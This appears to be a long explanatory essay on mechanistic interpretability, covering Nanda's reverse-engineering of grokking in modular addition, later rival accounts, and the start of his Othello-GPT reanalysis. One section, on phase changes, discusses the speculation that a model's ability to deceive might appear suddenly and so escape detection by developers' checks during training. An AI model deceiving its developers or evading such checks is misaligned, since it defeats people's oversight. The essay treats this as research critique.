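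Any pattern over the numbers 0 to 112 can be written as a constant plus cosine and sine waves at 56 frequencies, and a Fourier transform gives the amount of each wave. If a network stored its numbers in a way unrelated to these waves, all 56 frequencies would be present in similar amounts. In the embedding of Nanda's network, the amounts were close to zero for all but six frequencies. Later parts of the network used only five of those six, and Nanda could not explain why.

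The neurons had the same structure. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), the conference paper that grew out of the post, found that for 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency accounted for over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. The neurons formed a cluster for each frequency. The 44 neurons in the cluster for *k* = 14, for example, affected the output almost entirely through waves with *k* = 14.

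The most impressive result concerns the logits. For every pair of inputs the network produces 113 of them, so there are about 1.4 million in all. Nanda and Lieberum tried to reproduce them with

*A*₁ cos(*w*₁(*x* + *y* − *z*)) + … + *A*₅ cos(*w*₅(*x* + *y* − *z*))

which has one adjustable number *A* for each of the five frequencies. This formula explained 95% of the variance in the logits. When they used the formula's values in place of the network's own, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. If the missing 5% had been part of how the network added, leaving it out should have made the loss worse. The improvement itself had no practical importance, because the network was already getting every answer right and only became more confident.

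A good fit could still be a coincidence, so the paper also reports the effect of removing parts of the computation. The output layer reads the neurons along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.7 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

Nanda wrote that he had "fully" reverse-engineered the network, which is close to true for the addition algorithm. But he had not worked out how the network memorised its training data before it generalised. He also could not explain a small, sudden change at around epoch 43,000, so he analysed the network as it was before that point.

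### Measuring progress before the jump

Once Nanda knew which waves the finished network used, he could look for them in copies saved earlier in training. He defined two measures, both computed from the logits written as a sum of waves in *x* and *y*.

Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after deleting only the terms cos(*w*(*x* + *y*)) and sin(*w*(*x* + *y*)) at the important frequencies. Assuming that memorised answers are spread thinly over thousands of waves, the deletion should hardly affect a network that has only memorised, while one that relies on the addition algorithm should do very badly.

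To compute restricted loss, which the post calls trig loss, one does the reverse and keeps only the terms at the important frequencies (the paper also keeps a constant). It measures how well the addition algorithm would do without interference from memorised answers.

The paper divides the training of the main network into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Size of weights |
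|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high | rises |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | still high | rises | starts to fall | falls |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling | falls sharply |

For 8,000 epochs in the middle phase, the training loss stayed flat at a low level and the test loss at a high one. But the excluded loss rose, which shows that the network relied increasingly on the addition algorithm for its answers on the training data. Test accuracy stayed low because the remains of the memorised solution were adding large errors on unseen pairs. It jumped suddenly when the network lost those remains, by which time the algorithm was largely in place.

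These measurements count against an explanation that Beren Millidge suggested in a January 2022 blog post. He proposed that after memorizing its data, a network drifts at random among the weight settings that fit the data until it reaches one that generalizes. If so, there should be no steady progress before the network generalizes, but the two measures show steady progress over thousands of epochs.

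A possible objection is that Nanda chose the frequencies with hindsight, and measuring a network against its known endpoint can make even aimless changes look like progress. A footnote in the paper partly answers this. Computing excluded loss separately for all 56 frequencies and taking the largest value requires no knowledge of where the network ended up, and the resulting curves look much the same. Four more networks with different random starting weights went through the same phases, although they generalized at different times.

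Nanda's measurements rule out a long random search, but they don't rule out some luck very early in training. Daniel Kokotajlo asked in a comment how a random walk differs from the idea that a network contains useful fragments of the algorithm from the start. Nanda agreed that the two are hard to tell apart, because a network might also stumble on such fragments in its first 200 steps.

### Why the network generalized late

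The post explains the delay by comparing how much weight memorising and the addition algorithm need, and how quickly each is learned. Memorising takes more weight as the number of training pairs grows, whereas the algorithm takes the same amount however many pairs there are. With enough data, the algorithm needs less weight to reach a given loss, so weight decay favours it. But its parts are of little use without one another, so training improves them only slowly at first, while memorised answers reduce the loss immediately. The network therefore memorises first and then moves gradually to the algorithm.

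This fits the results with different amounts of data. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalized at once, those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalized after 40,000 epochs, and grokking occurred in between. Without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights, Nanda's networks did not grok.

Nanda also separated the delay in grokking from its suddenness. When he trained the network on 95% of the pairs, the delay disappeared, but the loss still dropped abruptly partway through training. He called such a drop a phase change and guessed that any task with one would show grokking if he limited the data and used weight decay. He then tried three other tasks, including five-digit addition and predicting repeated sequences, and produced grokking in all of them. For five-digit addition, he found by trial and error that about 700 examples was the right amount of data to produce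 it.

### From forum post to conference paper

The paper appeared in January 2023 and was accepted by ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley and Jess Smith, an independent researcher, had joined as authors. The algorithm and the main results stayed the same.

The largest addition was a check on whether the first network was typical. The team varied the starting weights, the amount of data, the number of layers and the modulus. Every network that had weight decay and learned to generalize used some version of the algorithm, usually with three to five frequencies. The fit was sometimes worse. One network, trained on 80% of the pairs, had only two main frequencies, and the cosine formula explained just 64% of the variance in its logits. The network trained modulo 53 needed a weight decay of 5 to generalize, and the one trained modulo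 401, with 30% of the pairs, generalized immediately.

Some networks used dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, instead of weight decay. These also grokked in some settings, but their embeddings contained many more frequencies, and the formula fitted the weakest frequencies less well, at 71–74%. So the algorithm appeared repeatedly, but how neat it was depended on the training method.

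The emphasis also changed between the post and the paper. The post opens by claiming that grokking is really about phase changes, and discusses what this might mean for alignment. The paper puts most of its speculation about phase changes in an appendix and focuses on "progress measures", quantities that improve smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour. Steinhardt suggested this framing. Boaz Barak and colleagues had introduced the term in 2022 in research on a different artificial task, as *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) recounts. Barak's group derived a measure from theory, whereas Nanda and colleagues found theirs by reverse-engineering a trained network. Nanda and colleagues admit that their measures apply only to this task, took a lot of manual work, and cannot predict when the sudden change will happen.

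### A solution without training

In the same month Andrey Gromov, a physicist at Meta and the University of Maryland, published *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), which gives a formula for weights that do modular addition without any training.

The network has one hidden layer, and each of its neurons squares its input. Gromov chose the weights so that a neuron receives cos(*wx* + *a*) + cos(*wy* + *b*), where *a* and *b* shift the waves sideways. Squaring this produces several terms, including

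2 cos(*wx* + *a*) cos(*wy* + *b*) = cos(*w*(*x* + *y*) + *a* + *b*) + cos(*w*(*x* − *y*) + *a* − *b*)

The first term on the right contains the sum *x* + *y*. The neuron's output weight for the answer *z* is another wave, cos(*wz* + *c*). If *c* = *a* + *b*, the shifts cancel in the part of the result that depends on *x* + *y* − *z*, so this part adds up across neurons. The other parts keep their random shifts and largely cancel out if there are enough neurons. The total is high for the right answer and close to zero for the rest, as in the last column of the table for modulo 7.

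Gromov then trained networks of this kind in the ordinary way. Their weights were also waves, and *a* + *b* − *c* was strongly concentrated around zero, as the formula requires. He also found that the weights grew closer to pure waves from the beginning of training, and did so faster once the network began to generalize. This agrees with Nanda's finding of hidden progress.

Gromov cites the forum post, so the two results are not entirely independent. But he reached the solution by algebra and Nanda by examining a trained network, and they studied different network designs. Nanda had also trained a simple network without attention, which learned the same algorithm and had a cluster of neurons for every frequency, much as in Gromov's formula.

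Gromov and Nanda differ on weight decay. Gromov's networks grokked with plain gradient descent and no restraint on the weights, and their weights grew as they began to generalize, whereas Nanda's shrank. To explain earlier reports of grokking without weight decay, Nanda and colleagues suggested that sudden spikes in the loss, which a common training method called Adam can produce, might have the same effect. But Gromov didn't use Adam in these runs and didn't see the large rise in the weights that accompanies such spikes. The two agree on how the networks add, but Gromov's results mean that weight decay can't be the general reason why networks start doing so late.

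### The reanalysis under the five tests

The reanalysis passes the intervention test more clearly than the others. In each of the four extra networks, deleting the important frequencies raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11, while deleting all the others lowered it. Liu and colleagues could also change when a network generalized, but they did so by adjusting the training settings, whereas Nanda could remove the network's ability to add by deleting a few frequencies he had named in advance.

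The work has a mixed record on prediction. Nobody foresaw the algorithm, and Nanda emphasises that he had not thought of it until he saw it in the weights. He correctly guessed before the experiments that other tasks would also show grokking, though being free to search for a suitable amount of data made success more likely. After he found the algorithm in one network, it kept turning up in others that he might have expected to differ, which is a stronger point in his favour.

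Testing the reanalysis against rival explanations supports it over the long random walk, but does not show which account of what starts the process is correct.

The analysis of the network uses hardly any alignment vocabulary, so the deletion test removes little. Only "phase change" needs checking. Replacing it with "sudden improvement" leaves a real claim, that performance on these tasks improves suddenly even when data is plentiful and there is no delay. But calling the improvement a phase change doesn't explain why it is sudden. Nanda acknowledged this, writing that he had reduced his confusion about grokking to his confusion about phase changes.

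Other researchers have taken up the work, though its influence is hard to separate from that of Gromov's formula. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends the formula to sums of more than two numbers and reports that a network trained to add four numbers modulo 11 learned similar weights. Theorists still use modular addition to study how networks learn, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) cites Nanda and colleagues as an example. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), calls grokking the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely. It also notes that researchers typically derive such a measure from the finished network and then apply it to earlier stages of training. To give warning of a sudden change, the measure would have to be available before training finished.

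## How well did the explanation of grokking, and the lessons drawn from it, hold up?

In their January 2023 conference paper, Nanda and his co-authors reported finding addition by rotation in every network that used weight decay and learned to generalize. Five months later, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described networks that did the same task perfectly by another method. They called Nanda's algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

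### A second way to add

Both methods place the numbers around a circle. The Clock adds the two angles, while the Pizza finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which usually lies inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, as do 0 and 4, and 7 and 9 (16 wraps around to 4). The midpoints of all pairs with that sum lie on the line from 2 o'clock to 8 o'clock. Pairs that add up to 5 have their midpoints on a line 15 degrees further round. A network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is nearest to, and the regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

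For inputs *x* and *y*, and with *w* as in Nanda's algorithm, the midpoint is

cos(*w*(*x* − *y*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*x* + *y*)/2), sin(*w*(*x* + *y*)/2))

The part in the second bracket gives the direction of the line, at half the angle of the sum. The network has to double that angle, and it can do so because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*. Neurons that replace negative numbers with zero can easily produce absolute values, so the Pizza never has to multiply one input by the other. The score for a candidate answer *z* comes out at about

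|cos(*w*(*x* − *y*)/2)| cos(*w*(*x* + *y* − *z*))

This is the Clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. On the clock face the factor is 0.87 for 1 and 3, 0.5 for 0 and 4, and zero for 5 and 11, which are opposite each other. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre of the circle, where all the lines cross, so a single circle gives the network no information about their sum.

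Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. They trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and another with constant attention. They then reduced each network's embeddings to a single circle. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at certain distances between the inputs, as the Pizza formula implies. That formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The ordinary-attention network's accuracy did not depend on the distance.

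The group could also change which algorithm networks learned by mixing constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. Networks with little ordinary attention learned the Pizza and those with a lot learned the Clock, with a sharp change in between. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the Clock.

Zhong and colleagues ran every possible input through the Pizza's neurons and confirmed that they double the angle, but didn't work out how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later showed that the neurons carry out a kind of numerical integration, in which many small contributions add up to an approximate area under a curve.

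Another result in the Pizza paper limits how widely both algorithms apply. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in clean circles, as did 6–12% of those with two to four layers. Others used lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which the paper does not explain. The criterion for a clean circle was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have had untidy circles. Even so, Nanda's finding described the networks he had trained better than networks that add in general.

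### One network, two explanations

By then Nanda had already helped extend the rotation algorithm to other tasks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine rearrangements of objects. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and carrying out one rearrangement after another has the same effect as a single rearrangement. Mathematicians can represent each rearrangement by a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two rearrangements.

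According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up matrices for the inputs *a* and *b* and multiplies them. It then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for a candidate answer *c* and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. If *c* is right, the product is the identity matrix, which has the highest possible diagonal sum. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so Nanda's algorithm is a special case.

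The evidence resembled Nanda's. Two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores, and using only this part of the scores cut the test loss by 70%. But networks with different random starting weights learned different sets of matrices, and in different orders. The paper took this as evidence for "weak universality", meaning that networks share general principles, and against "strong universality", meaning that they end up with the same circuits. This matters because interpretability researchers study small models partly in the hope that the findings will carry over to large ones.

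In December 2023 a group led by a researcher at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI lab, disputed the algorithm itself in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023). They rebuilt the same set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They concluded that the network uses cosets. In the simplest case, a coset is the set of all rearrangements that put a particular object in a particular place, such as object 5 in first place. A neuron adds a number for the first rearrangement to a number for the second, and the total is zero only if the combined rearrangement puts object 5 first. A positive total makes the neuron fire, which rules out every answer with object 5 in first place. Enough such neurons together rule out every answer except the right one.

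Stander and colleagues also proved that a network that counts shared cosets will produce scores that correlate with those Chughtai's algorithm predicts, so the good fit to the scores could not decide between the two accounts. One of their interventions could distinguish them. A coset neuron ignores negative totals, although these rule out the answer just as well as positive ones, so it should work better if it used the absolute value. When they made this change in 128 trained networks, accuracy stayed at 100% and the average loss fell, which the matrix algorithm gives no reason to expect. Their acknowledgements thank Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]".

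Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then partly reconciled the two sides in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found that the networks had learned small sets of vectors, such as five evenly spaced ones in four dimensions. The matrices shuffle these vectors in the same way as the rearrangements shuffle the objects. All the rearrangements that send a given vector to the same place make up a coset, so each side had seen part of the same structure.

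Wu's group then set a harder test than variance explained. They turned each explanation into a computer program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. If the explanation leaves out something important, the program can guarantee very little. The program built from their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks trained on five objects, and it ran three times faster than trying every input. They could get no useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone.

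### Does one description cover all these networks?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), mostly based at McGill University, tried to bring together the rival accounts of modular addition. They start from an old theorem about remainders. For example, if a number leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13, it must be 10 modulo 91. Several numbers from 0 to 90 meet each condition, but only 10 meets both.

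A prime modulus such as 113 cannot be split up like this, but the networks do something similar. A neuron tuned to one wave is active only when the answer is near a peak of that wave, so its activity narrows the answer to a rough list of candidates. Neurons tuned to other waves give other lists, and the right answer is on all of them. McCracken's group found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention.

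An account this abstract might fit anything, which was Kitcher's worry about trivial unification. But it does make a quantitative prediction. Suppose a network adds *m* waves of equal size with randomly chosen frequencies, and the modulus is *n*. McCracken and colleagues prove that, with probability at least *ρ*, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than *δm* if

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)) / (ln(π/*δ*) − 1)

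For *ρ* = 0.9 and *δ* = 0.1, six waves are enough when *n* = 113, and only seven are needed when *n* = 1,009. As the formula suggests, the number of frequencies the networks used grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus. This helps explain why Nanda's network used about five frequencies and not two or fifty, which he had left as an open question.

Nanda had also not known why a network learns some frequencies and not others. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* explains this for a simplified network. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of waves. The wave that is largest at the start, and whose input and output parts are best aligned, grows exponentially faster than the rest until the neuron contains almost nothing else. This supports the view that a network contains useful fragments of the algorithm before training begins, which Nanda had found hard to distinguish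 from luck early in training.

Later in 2025 the McGill group went further and argued, in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), that the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm. They downloaded the Clock network that Zhong's group had published and looked at the totals its neurons receive. If the attention layer had already added the angles, these totals would have traced a circle, but they filled a disc, as in the Pizza network. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed nearly the same pattern with either kind of attention. The paper concludes that the Clock could exist in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

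That conclusion applies to the Clock as Zhong's group defined it, with attention doing all the multiplication. Nanda had written that attention and neurons both did the multiplication, and in his attention-free network neurons did it alone, so his account has held up better than the name "Clock". Zhong's group also judged networks largely by their outputs, which did differ, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared an early stage of the calculation. Their new networks trained on 90% of the number pairs, compared with 30% in Nanda's main experiment. The circles, the waves and the cancellation between frequencies have held up for networks with circular embeddings, but researchers still disagree about how networks combine the two inputs.

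### Does weight decay cause the delay?

Nanda explained that networks grok late because weight decay gradually favours the general algorithm over memorized answers. That explanation was always less certain than his explanation of how the networks add.

Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this idea more precise in 2023. They called a circuit efficient if it produces high scores from small weights. Since memorizing becomes less efficient with more data, there should be a critical amount of data at which the memorizing and generalizing circuits are equally efficient. From this they derived two new predictions, and they observed both. A network that has already grokked should lose its ability to generalize if it continues training on less than the critical amount ("ungrokking"). A network trained on close to the critical amount should improve late but reach only a middling test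 accuracy ("semi-grokking"). On the prediction test, this is a clear advance on the forum post, which mostly explained curves that Nanda had already seen.

The strength of weight decay also has a fairly regular effect. Nanda and Lieberum reported that a network with a weight decay of 0.01 grokked, but took 60 times as long as one with a weight decay of 1. They argued that any amount above zero would eventually produce grokking. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tested eight strengths of weight decay with ten networks each. All the networks grokked at strengths from 0.1 to 1, about six times faster at 1 than at 0.1. None grokked at 5, because such strong decay kept the weights too small.

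None grokked at 0.01 either, which seems to contradict the post. But in those runs the measure of weight size had fallen only from about 14,700 to 11,900, whereas networks that grokked at 0.1 ended up below 2,000. They may simply have needed more time. If weight decay shrinks the weights by a constant proportion at each step, the delay should be proportional to

ln(*V*₁/*V*₂) / *λ*

where *λ* is the weight decay, *V*₁ is the size of the weights after memorizing and *V*₂ is their size after grokking. The measured delays followed this formula approximately, though networks with stronger decay were somewhat faster than it implies.

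A delay that depends on weight decay does not show that two circuits are competing. When a network has more weights than training examples, some combinations of weights can change without affecting its outputs on the training data, though they still affect its outputs on new data. The training loss does not depend on these combinations, so only weight decay shrinks them, and it does so slowly. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) solves this case exactly for linear models and finds a delay inversely proportional to the weight decay, with a matching result in modular addition. These linear models grok without first building a complicated algorithm. Nanda's evidence that his network did build one comes from his progress measures, and the timing alone would not have shown it.

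Researchers also disagree about whether the size of the weights causes grokking. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that networks grok when their weights shrink to a particular total size. With a fixed task and weight decay, this size varied by only 1–2% when the researchers doubled the share of the data used for training. They conclude that weight size controls how fast a network groks. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) compared networks with matched weight sizes and found instead that the best signal that a network was about to generalize was the concentration of its internal representations in a few directions. The two results are compatible if weight size controls how fast a network groks and the change in representations improves its answers.

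### Grokking without weight decay

Gromov's networks grokked without weight decay in 2023, and a theory from Tanishq Kumar and colleagues (2024) may explain why. They proposed that grokking is the transition from "lazy" to "rich" training. In lazy training, which can happen when a network starts with large weights, the network fits its training data through many tiny adjustments that leave its internal features almost as random as before. In rich training, it changes those features to suit the task. On this view, the delay comes from a bad starting point, and weight decay is one of several things that can shorten it.

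The most recent work supports separating the two. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (October 2026) analyses a model in which generalization comes late even without weight decay. In that model, weight decay changes how long the delay lasts and determines whether the model can reach a given test accuracy. The paper also points out that a theory of grokking has to explain why test performance stays poor after training accuracy is high, not just why training is slow.

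Some of the disagreement may come from rounding. Thilak and colleagues had linked grokking to "slingshots", sudden spikes in the loss that seemed to move a network into a new region. Nanda and Lieberum found that the spikes in their own runs came from float32, the computer's number format, which rounds the loss on a single example to zero if it falls below about 0.00000012. Once a network has memorized an example that well, the example stops influencing training. The network then starts to change its answer to that example, and the loss jumps. When Nanda used a more precise format to calculate the loss, the large spikes disappeared and the network still grokked.

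He mentioned this near the end of the post, as a loose observation. In 2025 Lucas Prieto and colleagues published an account of grokking centred on rounding errors. They argued that, without weight decay, these errors can stop a network from learning before it generalizes. If they are right, weight decay may have looked essential in some earlier experiments because it kept the numbers in a range the computer could handle. Nanda had found the fault, but his post did not draw this conclusion.

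### Are phase changes everywhere?

In the forum post, Nanda also made the much broader suggestion that sudden improvements, or phase changes, happen whenever a network builds a circuit out of parts that are useless on their own. His main example was the induction head, which language models use to continue repeated text. One attention head records which token came before each token. A second looks for an earlier appearance of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. If a text has already mentioned "Dursley", split into "D", "urs" and "ley", the two heads together predict "urs" after the next "D".

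Neither head helps much without the other, so training improves both slowly until they begin to reinforce each other. Nanda checked part of this by training a network on random sequences that contained a repeated stretch. The previous token doesn't help predict the next one in these sequences, so the first head could not have reduced the loss by itself, but the network still learned the task. This rules out the simplest alternative, that a network first learns one part because it is useful on its own and adds the other later.

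Large models usually have smooth loss curves, which seems to count against the idea that networks learn in sudden jumps. Nanda answered that a smooth curve could be the average of many small jumps. When he trained a network on five-digit addition, the loss on each of the six digits of the answer dropped suddenly, at a different time for each digit. With fifteen-digit addition, there were sixteen drops.

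Nanda suggested that dangerous abilities might arrive in the same way. Developers who test a model throughout training might hope to catch clumsy attempts at deception before it becomes good at deceiving people. If the ability came from a circuit that formed suddenly, there might be no clumsy stage. Nanda called this "highly speculative". He had really done the project because he became absorbed in the puzzle on holiday, and he introduced the whole section on alignment as "post-hoc reasoning". He also thought grokking itself was probably irrelevant to large language models, because they rarely see the same text twice.

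There is some evidence for sudden changes in larger models. Nanda told AXRP that he and his colleagues at Anthropic had found induction heads in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters, and his post shows that these heads form within a narrow part of training. Chughtai and colleagues cite work on GPT-3, in which overall loss fell predictably as models got larger but the ability to do particular tasks could change abruptly. They also cite a study of the chess program AlphaZero, which learned many human chess concepts between training steps 10,000 and 30,000. Those 20,000 steps are a small part of the whole run, but they would leave plenty of time to notice a change.

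The way researchers score a task can also make progress look sudden, as Zhong and colleagues note about claims of emergent abilities in large language models. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer and only a perfect answer counts. If it gets each digit right half the time, it will succeed about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per digit it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore look like a sudden new ability. This objection applies to many of the larger examples that make the claim relevant to alignment, but not to Nanda's small networks, because he plotted the loss for each digit separately and still saw sudden drops.

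The bigger problem is that the claim allows almost any outcome. An ability should appear suddenly if it depends on one circuit, and gradually if it depends on many circuits that form at different times. Nanda himself said that deception might depend on many circuits in this way, and nobody knows how to count them in advance. Under the scoring rule for vague predictions, the claim would score close to zero whether deception developed suddenly or gradually.

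Nanda's progress measures also count against part of the warning, since they showed the algorithm developing long before test accuracy jumped. A sudden change in behaviour may therefore follow a long, detectable change inside the network, though only a measure available during training could give advance notice of it. *Spectral Entropy Collapse* proposes one such measure, the concentration of representations, which can be computed without knowing the final algorithm. The paper concerns small networks, and no comparable measure exists for deception.

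A different lesson in the post, that people must look inside a model to tell whether it is deceptive, has a stronger basis. Nanda took his success as a sign that this was feasible, and wrote that neural networks "seem to want to be understood". The dispute over cosets weakens the case for that optimism. Stander and colleagues had a tiny network, every possible input and a well-developed branch of mathematics, and they still found it extremely difficult to be confident in their conclusions. Two careful teams had explained the same network differently, and each had supporting experiments. To support claims about a large model's intentions based on its activations, researchers would need much better tests than the ones that first seemed sufficient here.

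### Nanda's own verdict

Nanda later assessed the work in LessWrong's annual review of posts from 2022. He was proud of it and thought its main achievement was proving that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network. He considered the algorithm itself and the insights about grokking much less interesting. Earlier, when a commenter called the post some of the most significant alignment work in years, he replied that he would not put it in that category.

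He listed several reasons why people overrate it. The techniques were specific to modular addition and were not much use on real models. Readers often thought grokking explained how language models learn, but he described it as fragile and said it appears only when the settings are just right. Something like "true reasoning" would probably involve many circuits, so he did not expect a model to grok it all at once. People also underestimated how much harder it is to interpret even a one-layer language model.

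The work did very well by the uptake test. The review names *A Toy Model of Universality*, *The Clock and the Pizza* and Varma's paper among those that built substantially on it. The work received more than 100 citations in under a year, though Nanda called many of them "semi-fake" because people cited it only to show that mechanistic interpretability existed as a field. He thought less than half of the benefit to the field came from publishing at a conference, and that a popular Twitter thread had mattered more. But he credited peer review and Lawrence Chan's work on the paper with making the writing and experiments much better.

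Nanda also thought it plausible that alignment researchers should put less effort into mechanistic interpretability and more into other approaches. He considered the study of small networks on mathematical tasks "largely played out" and had moved his own research to language models.

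## What did the linear reanalysis of Othello-GPT find?

In March 2023, two months after the grokking paper came out, Nanda posted his reanalysis of Othello-GPT. Researchers at Harvard, MIT and Northeastern University had trained the network, and their main conclusion was hard to reconcile with an assumption behind most of his work.

### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence memorizes correlations or forms a world model. An earlier team had trained language models on chess moves and inferred from the models' predictions that they tracked the board, but had not examined their internals. Li's group chose Othello because its rules are simpler than those of chess, but it still has far too many possible games to memorize.

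Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, with four discs already in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, sometimes because of a move several squares away, so working out the board from a list of moves requires calculation.

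The group wrote each game as a list of the squares played and trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next square. Each move was one of 60 symbols, and nothing in the input showed which squares were neighbours. The 20 million training games consisted of random legal moves, so the network learned which moves are legal, not which are good. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorization, the group trained another copy without any games that began on C5, one of the four possible opening squares, and its error rate was 0.02%.

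### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe got 20.4% of squares wrong. A probe with one extra layer, which could combine activations in non-linear ways, got 1.7% wrong. The same kind of non-linear probe got at least 25% wrong on an untrained network, so the probe was not just working out the board from the moves.

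The linear result was even worse than it looks, because many of the squares are easy to classify. On average over a game, about 47% of squares are empty, and each stays empty until somebody plays there. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong about 27% of the time. Linear probes on the untrained network had a similar error rate, 26.7% in the best layer. Training had apparently added very little information about colour that a linear probe could read.

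To test whether the network used the board, the group edited its activations. In each of the later layers, they adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the non-linear probe classified one chosen square as a different colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce.

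So the network used the information the probe had found. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board seemed to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

### Where the linear hypothesis came from

That conclusion seemed to contradict the linear representation hypothesis, which is much older than the forums' interest in it. In 1973 the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that concepts are like points in a space and that a relation between two concepts is the difference between their points. According to *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), they modelled solving "rat is to pig as goat is to what?" as finding the fourth corner of a parallelogram.

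Forty years later, three Microsoft researchers found the same geometry in a network trained to predict words. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) reported that the difference between the vectors for "apple" and "apples" was close to the difference between those for "car" and "cars". Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a point very near "queen". With this arithmetic, they correctly answered almost 40% of 8,000 questions about grammatical analogies, compared with a fraction of a percent for guessing.

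The analogy pattern in word vectors was less general than the famous examples suggest. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report that one popular set of word vectors scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one. They credit *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) with popularizing the name "linear representation hypothesis" and the modern version of the idea, which is about directions in activation space. By their count, two new papers used the phrase in 2022 and 447 did in 2025.

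We can reasonably expect a network to store features as directions, because a neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of the residual stream and can detect any feature stored this way in a single step. Directions also make a network easier to study. If a weighted sum of the residual stream gives the state of a square, researchers can calculate how much each earlier component contributed to that sum.

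Nanda considered two explanations for the failure of the linear probes. Othello-GPT might store the board in a non-linear form that its later layers could use directly. Or it might store some simpler features as directions, and the non-linear probe might be calculating the colours from those. He expected the second, but thought the successful edits were moderate evidence for the first. If the first had been true, he would have been more pessimistic about mechanistic interpretability in general.

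### A neuron that changed sides

Nanda's post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), describes how he found the answer, including his wrong turns. He took the first 30 moves of a game and changed the last one, which made the square C0 (columns are numbered from 0) illegal for the next player. Then he used activation patching, copying the activations of single neurons from the original game into the altered one. Patching just one neuron, number 1393 in layer 5, restored 75% of the network's score for C0.

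He looked through 50 games for the positions where this neuron was most active. In some of them D1 was white and E2 was black, and in others the reverse, but D1 always belonged to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move. C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal, so if C0 is empty, the player can capture the disc on D1 by playing on C0.

Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, who follow the same rules. To compute the legal moves, it needs information about which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, but not about their actual colour. Nanda called the two sides the "next" and "previous" player until Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, suggested "my" and "their" colour.

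Nanda wrote in his notes, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based." He tested the idea without examining more neurons, training one linear probe on positions with black to play and another on positions with white to play. Both were almost perfect. The black-to-play probe also worked fairly well on white's positions if he swapped its labels, and the two probes had learned nearly opposite directions.

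### Why a single colour probe fails

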